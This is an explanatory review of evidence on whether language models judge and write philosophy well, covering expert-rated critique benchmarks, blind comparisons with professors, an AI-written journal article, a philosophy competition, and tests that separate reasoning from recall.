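The margin of error for GPT-5 is ±0.016, so its lead over the next two models may be due to chance. The trend within each company is clearer, with newer and larger models generally doing better, as they do on other tests. If training models to please users or to be safe made them worse judges of arguments, the effect was too small to cancel the other improvements.

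Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of identical or closely related models, where one model in each pair used extended reasoning and the other didn't. Reasoning lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. Most of the changes were small. For example, the error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers' best guess is that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

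However, the prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning wrote out some reasoning first. A follow-up, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, compared step-by-step reasoning with none at all in a small evaluation. Reasoning reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, from 0.065 to 0.050. It reduced the error of Qwen 3.6-27B, a much weaker judge, only from 0.108 to 0.100. Some reasoning therefore seems to help a strong model, even if the extra reasoning available in 2025 didn't add much. Opus 4.8's error of 0.050 also suggests a substantial improvement on GPT-5's 0.080, though the follow-up may not have used the same critiques as the original ranking.

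### Do the experts agree with one another?

To compare the raters, Cooper and colleagues used a second measure that covers all seven scales. Half of it is the difference between the two raters' overall scores. The other half is a weighted average of their differences on the remaining scales, with the most weight on the product of strength and centrality. If the expert found a critique very unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count. On this measure, Claude Opus 4's rating of the first Aunt Dahlia critique is 0.73 away from Cooper's, while Chi Nguyen's is 0.045 away.

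The table shows how far three raters were from Cooper's first ratings on average, and how far GPT-5 was on the same critiques.

| Rater | Critiques in common with Cooper | Rater's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. Unlike the ranking error, this measure penalises a model for being too generous or too strict overall, which may explain part of the gap.

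The researchers also chose 52 critiques at random for a closer check. Four people rated all of them independently, and two others rated some. The raters then discussed their scores for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were told to change a score only because of the arguments, not merely because others disagreed. Each rater's average distance from the group's final average was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion, and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's average distance was 0.169.

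The final figures probably overstate the agreement, because people who talk for that long tend to converge, and each rater's own scores are part of the average. The first ratings are better evidence, and they were already closer to the average than GPT-5's were. Some of the initial disagreement came from careless mistakes. When Cooper rechecked most of her ratings, before seeing anyone else's, her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077.

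When the raters disagreed, it was usually because they had interpreted a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. They could sometimes judge a critique's quality separately from its conclusion, as the first thesis predicts. In one case, raters with opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was over a critique of the view that only interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. The critique uses a comparison between someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth. According to the critique, calling only the second person unfree to walk is counterintuitive, since both live with the same constraint. Three raters gave the critique 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, but Cooper gave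 it 0.35. How strong the critique seems depends on how compelling the rater finds the comparison, which is hard to separate from their own view of freedom.

This case also shows the risk of relying on one main rater. A model that gave the critique 0.7 would agree with three of the four experts but could lose marks in the ranking, which uses Cooper's ratings as the standard. Four of the six raters also co-wrote the paper and have discussed the standards at length, so they may agree more than other philosophers would. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of other datasets, found too little transparency about who the raters were and too little social diversity among them. Cooper and colleagues name their raters, but a group of six can't be very diverse.

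Some evidence suggests that agreement extends beyond such small groups. Pruś (2026), in *Jak krytycznie analizować argumenty?* ("How to critically analyse arguments?"), describes a study in which more than a hundred argumentation scholars from around the world rated the same ten arguments. Their ratings were very similar despite clear differences in worldview. Many of the scholars combined several methods intuitively, and some couldn't name any method they had used. Ten arguments is a small sample, and people who study argumentation may share standards that other philosophers reject. But the result makes it less likely that the agreement between Cooper and her colleagues is peculiar to them.

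### Could a model succeed by judging the style?

A second caveat is that a model could score well without following the arguments. In the dataset, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could get a good score by preferring long critiques in the researchers' style. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this wouldn't be very difficult.

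At least one model had the opposite bias and scored bad critiques higher when a model had written them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that the expert had given 0.1 or less. Qwen 3.6-27B gave the 58 model-written ones an average of 0.72 and the 42 human-written ones an average of 0.62. It gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. It may have taken fluent, confident prose as a sign of quality. Part of the difference could also come from the dataset, because the researchers deliberately included some machine critiques that had fooled earlier judges. Either way, a shortcut that treats machine prose as weak can't explain this model's score.

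The shortcut is a more serious worry for a model trained on the ratings. In the follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, using the expert's rating as the target. They split the dataset five different ways, each time training on one part and testing on the rest. The error fell all five times, closing about half of the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus. The post gives separate figures on weak critiques for one of the splits, and there the fine-tuned model no longer rated any of them 0.9 or higher.

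The researchers tested the model on reworded critiques to find out whether it had only learned to recognise machine prose. It still did better than the untrained version, so it hadn't just memorised features of the original wording. The results were less clear for translations into Mandarin, where training made the model worse in two of the five cases. For one division, the researchers also trained the model four times as long, and its error fell from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

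Some shortcuts, such as preferring critiques that give a detailed example, would still work after rewording and translation. The longer experiment trained the model on only 262 critiques, surely too few to teach it philosophy from scratch. The model probably had much of the ability already and needed training to use it. But that many critiques might be enough to teach it some of the main rater's preferences, which would lower its error without making it a better judge.

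The third caveat is that few positions have a good spread of strong and weak critiques. When Cooper and colleagues posted the dataset, only 279 positions had at least two rated critiques, and many had only bad ones. If an expert scores four critiques of a position at 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, a model's error on that position will be small however it ranks them, and will depend on differences that may be noise. The problem is worse in small samples. On the 52 critiques in the closer check, the raters' first scores had ranking errors between 0.007 and 0.024, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. But its margin of error was 0.07, so on this measure the sample is too small to show that GPT-5 was worse than the human raters.

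### Newer models on a larger dataset

By August 2026, the researchers had expanded the dataset to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, and named it Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). According to Epoch AI, a model's main score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the correlation is calculated across the whole dataset, it can include positions with a single critique. The scores still depend heavily on one rater, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the critiques and gave about two thirds of the ratings.

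The dataset isn't public, which reduces the risk that models have seen the ratings in training. Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling for this score at about 85, well above the best models' scores. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, 73.6. LMCA makes up 60% of that index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, even if it had perfect scores on the other two tests.

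Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. The ceiling is below 100 because the experts' ratings contain some noise. A model that judged every critique as well as possible would score about 85, and to score much higher it would also have to predict the raters' mistakes and personal preferences.

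## Can models write philosophy that experts value?

A model might recognise a good objection and still be unable to write a good article. Whether experts value the philosophy a model writes depends on the standard they apply. A summary of a debate can help a philosopher even if no journal would publish it, and journals publish many competent articles that don't solve the problem they discuss. Philosophers now use models for some tasks, and one journal has knowingly published an article that a model mostly wrote. But there is no well-documented case of a model solving a philosophical problem.

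### What philosophers missed in 2024

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments about how they work and what they thought of language models. Those who had hardly used a model tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a topic of their choice. Some of the philosophers thought models were useful for teaching undergraduates or learning about a new subject, but none thought the models of the time could reliably help with the harder thinking. They described the models as "boring", "bland" and "cowardly".

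The philosophers said their ideas usually start from a puzzle, such as an ambiguous term or a claim with an absurd consequence, and that they mostly find these puzzles in conversation and reading. They wanted a conversation partner who would work through a half-formed idea charitably but also push it forward. Ye and colleagues conclude that models lacked "selfhood" (memory, beliefs and consistency) and "initiative" (curiosity and proactivity). A model that gives both sides of every question offers no position to argue against, and one that only responds to requests is little help to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask.

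These complaints are partly about how companies had fine-tuned their assistants, so the interviews are better evidence about the products of 2024 than about what language models could do.

By the end of that year, people were arguing about whether newer models had made such criticisms outdated. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024), Rob Hughes posted a transcript of OpenAI's o1 struggling with variations on classic brainteasers. Another commenter suspected that companies patch their models whenever such a puzzle goes viral, which would make only new puzzles a fair test. Brainteasers are a poor guide to a model's usefulness in philosophy, because philosophers mostly need help with problems that have no trick answer.

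Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) introduced PhilLit, a tool two philosophers built to provide comprehensive and reliable reviews of the philosophical literature. General chatbots are risky for this because they may rely on odd or even imaginary sources. A good literature review would help people get to know a subject, which some of the interviewees already found models useful for, but it wouldn't give them the partner they wanted, who has views and argues for them.

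Some people doubt that even an excellent AI partner would help. One of the 49 responses to Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) came from a reader who uses AI to look into medical symptoms. This reader values philosophy as a road to "psychological and social liberation", which includes learning to think for yourself, and doesn't see how AI could contribute to that. If the benefit of philosophy comes from doing the thinking, a better model won't provide it. This is an objection to relying on a model for your own development, and it doesn't count against using one to find a mistake in an article.

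### Blind ratings from 2023 to 2025

The philosophers in those interviews knew they were judging a machine. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combined yearly interviews with ratings of unlabelled answers. The 16 participants were Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students, from undergraduates to professors. Each year, every participant proposed at least two questions they thought would best distinguish human answers from a machine's.

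Eleven other philosophers, all professors, each answered one of these questions, which the researchers assigned at random. A model answered every question, each in a new session. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using a rubric they had designed together.

| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
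| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

In 2025, the model scored higher on every quality. Its lead was largest on coherence and smallest on originality.

| Quality (2025) | GPT-4.5 | Professors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Argumentative rigour | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
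| Philosophical depth | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Originality | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

The questions covered six kinds of task, from defining a concept to defending an argument under challenge, but Meng and colleagues don't give separate scores for each. So we can't tell from the ratings whether GPT-4.5 was better at explaining Kant than at defending a view of its own. The researchers report that models are good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, and poor at dialectical reasoning, but they base this on the interviews.

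The professors' average rose by 0.46 points over the three years, although the same 11 people wrote the answers each time. They probably didn't become much better philosophers in that time. More likely, the questions suited them better or the raters became more generous, and either change could have raised the model's scores too. The difference between the two averages is therefore a better measure of the model's progress than its own average, which rose by 1.5 points. The difference moved by about one point in the model's favour.

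The comparison may also be unfair to the professors. A logician might have had to answer a question about aesthetics, and participants received only 40 yuan a year, or about $6, so the professors had little reason to put much effort into their answers. Their average for each year depends on only 11 answers. Meng and colleagues report no significance tests and describe their analysis as ongoing. They also include a chart of completion times for humans, AI and the two together, but their methods section doesn't describe that comparison. These problems make the exact figures hard to trust.

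The raters are less likely to have simply favoured machines. They may sometimes have recognised the model's style, but most doubted that a machine could do philosophy. Garcia and colleagues also found that people agree less with justifications they believe came from a machine. But only four of the 16 participants were professors when the study began, and students may give more credit than specialists to a clear, well-organised answer.

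### What the raters came to count as philosophy

The participants became more certain that the model wasn't really doing philosophy, even as its scores rose. In 2023, many of them dismissed ChatGPT, and one called it "a sophisticated parrot". A year later, most had found some use for it. One had it sort philosophers' definitions of the sublime, but insisted on doing the comparison and analysis herself. By 2025, the objections were about whether a machine could think philosophically at all. A professor of metaphysics asked whether a model that can analyse Kant's "thing-in-itself" could ever feel cut off from it, as people do when life frustrates them.

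The published version of the study (2026) describes the change in similar terms. In a passage quoted in Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026), it reports that participants increasingly recognised the models' formal competence but "sharpened the boundaries they drew" around genuinely philosophical thinking. Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, considers whether the participants were defensively moving the goalposts. The researchers suggest instead that the study drew participants' attention to parts of philosophy they regarded as irreducibly human, such as embodied experience and the willingness to question one's own concepts. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly right.

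Some of the participants' criticisms are compatible with their ratings. One participant challenged a model's argument about free will by trying to show that it led to an absurd conclusion. He said the model either repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. This weakness shows up in conversation, so raters who see only a single written answer can't detect it. They also can't tell from the answer whether its author has ever been frustrated by life.

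Originality, by contrast, was on the rubric. In interviews, participants said that models only spliced existing concepts together, yet they gave GPT-4.5 a slightly higher originality score than they gave the professors. With so few answers, the lead of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. But if models were as unoriginal as participants said, we would expect the professors to have scored clearly higher.

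### An article written mostly by Claude

An article has to sustain an argument for much longer than the answers in these studies. In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published one that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, compares his role in producing it to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest. The journal names Goldstein as the author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments at the end.

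Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*, counts the article among AI-written work in peer-reviewed journals. Peer review is normally a demanding test, but Goldstein and the journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, both described the article's publication as an experiment, so its quality may not have been the only reason to publish it. Goldstein also did some of the hardest work himself. The article is evidence that a model can write most of a publishable paper under an expert's supervision, but not that the model could have chosen a thesis worth defending or found the errors that Goldstein corrected.

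Later that month, the journal banned AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the new policy's reason, which is that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to identify talent. This reason applies no matter how good an article is. Even if Claude wrote better articles than any living philosopher, publishing them wouldn't help anyone decide which philosopher to hire.

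Nobody knows how much other published philosophy comes from models. Amos Wollen, in a piece linked in *Mini-Heap* (Weinberg 2026), reports that some authors in philosophy journals are not disclosing that they used AI to write their articles. Disclosure can damage an author's reputation, according to *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025), which gives authors a motive to keep quiet. The known cases may therefore understate how often journals accept a model's writing. They also don't show how often journals reject it, and some journals have received many AI-generated submissions. The editors of several leading journals will discuss a common response at a conference in New York in April 2027.

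### A competition that is still running

The philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organising a more open test. According to their announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*, entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, but some human guidance was allowed, and entrants had to report how they produced it. The 12 judges announced so far include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran, and more will be added. The three main prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is for creative methods. Forethought is funding the competition, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

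Every entry also needed a "human custodian" who gave a real name and email address. Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, describes an email from an AI agent calling itself Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words but had no custodian. Weinberg wondered whether the email was a joke, but replied with questions. One answer was that the competition's results would show only what an AI does "when a human vouches". The rule does little to weaken the test, because a custodian can handle the submission without contributing any philosophy.

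The selection of essays matters more. An entrant could generate a thousand essays and submit the best three, so a good winning essay would show what models can produce when a person selects carefully, not what they usually produce. Schwitzgebel and colleagues avoided this problem in the Dennett experiment by discarding answers only for reasons unrelated to quality. The judges will also know they are reading AI-generated work, and the announcement doesn't mention any human essays for comparison. Someone will presumably win first prize even if all the essays are mediocre, so the judges' comments will be more informative than the ranking, especially if they say whether they would recommend an essay to a journal or had learned anything from it.

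### Is a text's human origin evidence of its worth?

In the post that Daily Nous quoted in July 2026, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that journals should reject AI-written submissions. He accepts that an argument is equally sound whether a philosopher or a model writes it, even if their texts are identical, but he thinks authorship still matters when we decide what to read. We have limited time, and outside our own specialities we often can't judge every detail. We therefore need evidence about how good the evidence in a text is likely to be, and he thinks expert authorship provides some.

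Schwitzgebel also doubts that a philosopher can fix the problem by checking a model's draft. A reader can easily accept a word that is only roughly right, without the search for the right word that writing the sentence requires. This worry would apply to parts of Goldstein's article, since he approved drafts he hadn't written. But he also corrected errors and developed arguments, so he did more than approve them.

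Dale Miller gave the main reply in the comments. He agreed that human authorship is useful evidence about an unknown paper on the internet. But he argued that publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's worth that the author's identity hardly matters, so it is unclear why *Ethics* should refuse AI-written papers that pass its review. Another commenter answered that published papers vary a lot in quality, even in the top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees.

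Some invented numbers show what this disagreement turns on. Suppose 25% of submissions by philosophers are worth reading and 5% of submissions by models are. A journal accepts half of the worthwhile papers and 5% of the others. An accepted paper by a philosopher is then worth reading with a probability of

0.25 × 0.5 / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 77%.

For an accepted paper by a model, the same calculation gives a 34% chance that it is worth reading. Acceptance raises that chance a lot, but it still depends on who wrote the paper. If the journal accepted only 1% of the papers that weren't worth reading, the chances would be 94% for a human's paper and 72% for a model's. Miller's reply therefore gets stronger as peer review gets more reliable.

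Schwitzgebel's argument is more persuasive about submissions than about published articles. Referees' time is scarce, and with these numbers they would have to read 20 papers by models to find a worthwhile one, but only four by philosophers. However, the argument depends on models' work being worse on average, which Schwitzgebel believes it is, partly because of how experts choose their words. If future models wrote better papers than most philosophers, the same reasoning would favour reading the models' papers first.

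Eli Alshanetsky, another commenter, agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's wording but pointed out that nobody can publicly verify who wrote a text. A journal that requires human authorship would have to rely on editors' guesses about style and on authors' honesty, which is not enough if Wollen is right about undisclosed use.

### Has a model solved a philosophical problem?

David Strohmaier wrote in *AI for Philosophy* (October 2026) that there were so far no well-documented instances of AI systems solving philosophical problems. He is a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge who expects AI to transform philosophy, so he had no motive to play down its successes. He also says that models struggle to produce truly innovative insights, tend to dwell on minor technical points, and can write painful prose. He describes reviewing a computer science paper, clearly written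 by AI, that dwelt on negligible details and left important information to an appendix.

Logic, which philosophers and mathematicians share, is the most promising place to look for a counterexample. Two days before Strohmaier's post, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open mathematical problems. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, quotes a report that some of the results were in mathematical logic. A theorem in logic can matter to philosophy, for example by showing that a theory of truth is inconsistent. But someone would still have to argue that the theorem bears on a philosophical question, and OpenAI released the results as mathematics. Goldstein's article isn't a counterexample either, since he supplied its thesis.

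Solving a philosophical problem is a high standard, since philosophers rarely agree that a human has done it. A model could make an advance with less, such as a distinction or an unexpected case that specialists then have to take into account. The stopped clock was such an advance, because anyone who defines knowledge as justified true belief now has to deal with it. Strohmaier's remark about minor technical points suggests that models rarely manage this either, though that is his impression and he did not measure it.

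He is optimistic because questions in different parts of philosophy depend on each other. An answer in metaphysics may depend on claims about language, knowledge and physics, too many for one person to keep track of easily. AI agents could search all these debates for relevant claims, translate published theories into formal notation and use software to look for counterexamples. This work requires only the modest inventiveness that AI has already shown in mathematics, not good prose, and agents with more computing power can try more possibilities.

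This approach works best where software can check the results, and Strohmaier names decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics as the most promising areas. Elsewhere, someone has to judge whether a proposed counterexample is any good. Suppose agents generate 10,000 objections to a theory, 100 of them good, and a model screens them. If it keeps 80% of the good objections and 10% of the bad ones, it will pass on 80 good objections and 990 bad ones. Philosophers would then read about 13 objections for each good one they found. Generating more objections would not lower that number unless the screening also improved.

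Strohmaier replies that AI could still map the possible positions in far more detail than people can, and so help establish which can reach a rational equilibrium. That would be useful, but we can't tell from a detailed map which position to accept.

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are already building a system on this scale. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026), a post that Clay wrote with help from an AI, describes their prototype, Pensatura. Pensatura coordinates many AI tasks that investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It records each argument's premises separately from the claim about how they support the conclusion, so that later work can challenge either. When it can formalise an argument, it also uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It uses about two billion tokens a day, more than 600 times as many as DigiDan's training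 text contained.

Clay calls the aim "philosophy on demand", meaning judgements good and quick enough to inform important decisions. The prototype currently handles only philosophical questions about AI research. Clay finds it more impressive than he had imagined possible in 2019, but he is one of its makers, and he reports no test against philosophers or other models in his post. He is also asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success for such a system.

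## Do these results show that philosophical competence is being learned?

Clay asks what would count as success for a system that does philosophy. A high score on one test is not enough, because a model can do well with little reasoning, for example if it has already read the answer. The results so far are fairly good evidence that recent models have learned some parts of philosophical competence, mainly working out what a theory implies and telling better objections from worse ones. They are much weaker evidence that models can handle a problem unlike any they have read about, since few of the studies tested that directly.

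### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who can't follow a long sentence because they are tired still knows the grammar. A tourist who has memorised a phrasebook can ask for the station in flawless Hungarian without knowing the language.

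Researchers now draw a similar distinction in ethics. The philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere count a model as morally competent only if it bases its answers on morally relevant considerations, according to a university news report on their paper in *Nature* (UAB Reporter, 2026). May thinks talk of models' "moral expertise" presumes a capacity nobody yet has tests for. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

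*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, October 2026) proposed building tests around Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A researcher picks one rule, writes a program that generates problems of any size governed by that rule, and states each problem in at least two equivalent ways. A model counts as competent only if it answers every version correctly.

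Jiang and Zhai tried this with people standing in a line. The model reads comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and has to say whether one person is in front of another. A second version rewords some of the comparisons as "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles them. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original problems correctly but got both versions right only 57% of the time. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, was more than 99% accurate on lines up to that length. With 2,048 people, it answered 94% of the originals and 65% of the reworded versions correctly, though the researchers had also changed how they presented these longer problems.

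A test like this can show that a model fails the condition but not that it meets it, because there is always a longer line or another wording. The condition is also stricter than Chomsky's idea of competence. Few people could keep track of 1,024 names, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand "in front of". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical disputes about these systems, also points out that a failure may come from something unrelated to the ability in question. But the length of the line alone can't explain why a model gets one version right and an equivalent version of the same length wrong.

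Most of philosophy has no rule from which a program could generate correct answers, but some of decision theory does. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem holds either M dollars or nothing, the other box holds $1,000, and the predictor is right with probability p. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box if pM is greater than 1,000 + (1 − p)M, which is the same as

p > ½ + 500 / M.

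If the prize is $1 million, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box only when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If the prize is $2,000, the threshold is 75%. A researcher could vary the prize and the predictor's accuracy thousands of times, replace the boxes with safes or envelopes, and check whether the model's account of what the theory recommends changes at the right threshold. A model that had only learned that evidential decision theorists take one box would be wrong whenever the theory recommended taking both.

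### How much a pass proves

Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be competent or a mere imitator, and that a competent model would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If an imitator would pass 80% of the time, then after a pass the probability that the model is competent is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%.

The pass is almost no evidence of competence. If an imitator would pass only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives an 82% probability that the model is competent. The table also shows the probability if the model fails.

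| Imitator's pass rate | Probability of competence after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 20% | 82% | 11% |

Competent models are equally likely to pass either test, so the less likely an imitator is to pass, the stronger the evidence a pass provides. A model would have to pass the test that is easier for imitators 13 times to provide as much support as one pass on the harder test, even if the passes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since whatever helped an imitator pass once would help it again.

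Starting opinions matter too, so people who agree about everything in the experiment can still disagree about whether the model is competent. A sceptic who gives competence a 10% chance should raise it to 33% after a pass on the harder test, while an enthusiast who starts at 90% should raise it to 98%.

These pass rates are invented, but researchers can roughly estimate the imitator's rate by testing a system that probably lacks the ability. In Zhu and Lazar's study, when models listed the points that a good moral analysis should cover, even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, matched 81% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the best models. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence of unusual skill. Ordinary written analyses separated the models better, with the small model covering 54% of the points and the best models about 70%.

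### Other explanations of good results

A model may simply be recalling published arguments. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of a test question as contamination, and software that looks for matching strings of words can miss all three. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in every setting.

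Models may be recalling their training data, and this is the main concern with the survey comparisons and with tests built on famous arguments, such as those from encyclopedia articles. Recall is a poor explanation of the scores on DTBench, because most of its questions are original. It also doesn't explain models' ratings of objections well, because the full dataset isn't public.

The main threat to studies in which judges try to pick out the human author is that a model may fool the judges by imitating the author's style. In the Dennett experiment, judges only had to decide which answer was his. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of research with language models, nonetheless cites work on imitating Dennett and concludes that models can "convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning", at least for non-specialists.

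When a model only has to score objections to an argument, such as the Aunt Dahlia argument, or choose between options, it can't do better by writing well. It could be responding to the style of the objections it reads, but a model trained on expert ratings still did better than the untrained version when researchers reworded the objections.

Assistant training could also produce good results by favouring moderate answers. Compatibilism about free will, for example, is the most popular view among philosophers and also sounds like a compromise. This could explain the results of the survey comparisons and of studies in which the public rates a model's advice, but it can't explain success at ranking objections. On Cooper and colleagues' measure, a model that gave every objection the same middling score would tie on every pair and have the same error as one that guessed. GPT-5's error was less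 than half that.

Researchers often try to isolate the effect of assistant training by testing a base model, which has had only pre-training. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that such comparisons are risky. A base model produces plausible continuations of text, and a textbook question may plausibly be followed by a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore not always a failed attempt at the right one. The same caution applies to the experiments in which base models lacked an assistant's bias towards inaction.

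Finally, graders may reward fluency, which could have inflated the models' ratings when GPT-4.5 was compared with philosophy professors and GPT-4o's advice with Appiah's. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced their judges as well. But their results suggest that the judges weren't responding only to fluency. The models presumably wrote as fluently about the new cases as about the published ones, yet on the new cases they lost their lead at identifying what mattered morally.

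### Problems written after the training data ends

If a problem is newer than a model's training data, the model can't have read its solution. Kilov and colleagues came close to testing models on such problems by using unpublished stories, and Meincke and colleagues by comparing GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. But Kilov and colleagues' stories may not have been equally hard for every model. They had GPT-4o rewrite the stories, and GPT-4o then kept pace with the public at identifying relevant features, while three models from other companies fell behind.

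A newly written question can still pose a familiar problem. For example, a model can apply decades of commentary on trolley cases to a new one. The test needs questions that the existing literature doesn't directly help with, and enough experts who independently agree about which answers are good.

Researchers could instead use a model trained only on text from long ago. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM. To check for leaks, the researchers tested it and similar models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Knowledge of an event after a model's cutoff shows that later text leaked into its training data. A model with no such leaks can't have been trained on discussions of Newcomb's problem, which Nozick first published in 1969, so if it gave a good argument for taking one box or two, the argument couldn't have been memorized from the debate.

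But historical models are still limited. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write answers themselves. So we would learn little about current commercial models if a historical model failed at Newcomb's problem, and much more if it succeeded.

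### Famous cases in which the verdict flips

Another way to catch recall is to change a famous case so that the right verdict changes too. Suppose the woman's clock works perfectly, and the story mentions that it stopped for an hour last year. Most people would now say that she knows the time, but a model that repeats the verdict from the original story will say that she doesn't. Researchers should require a model to get both versions right, because one that always answers "she knows" will get the altered version right without reasoning about the case.

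In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 30 popular riddles. In one, the solver has to explain how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 85% of the original riddles and 51% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants solved 51% of the originals and 81% of the altered ones.

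Recall seems to explain part of the models' difficulty. Fascendini and colleagues asked each model to continue each original riddle from its first 40%. The model that remembered most reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Across the models, better memory of a riddle correlated with more success on the original and less success on the altered version. We would expect this if the models were retrieving a stock answer.

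However, none of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 91% across both kinds of riddle, so the weakness varies a lot between models. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), 11 models solved nearly all of 25 classic puzzles but did much worse on 149 altered versions. Prompting them to think in a structured way helped, but they still did worse on the altered versions. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that scores often fell by more than half on altered versions of familiar problems, even for reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, though those models are now old.

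There is less evidence from philosophical cases, and it is mixed. When a LessWrong user reduced the prize in Newcomb's problem to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, but Grok and Claude did not. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) includes a useful control. Some of its prompts begin "You know the Trolley Problem", while others describe the runaway trolley without naming the problem, because the name alone may trigger a trained response.

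May and his co-authors also recommend changing details that shouldn't matter. For example, lying to your spouse is easier to justify if you are planning a surprise party for them, but not if it is Tuesday. A competent model should take the party into account and ignore the day. If it changes its answer in both cases, it may just be sensitive to any change in the text.

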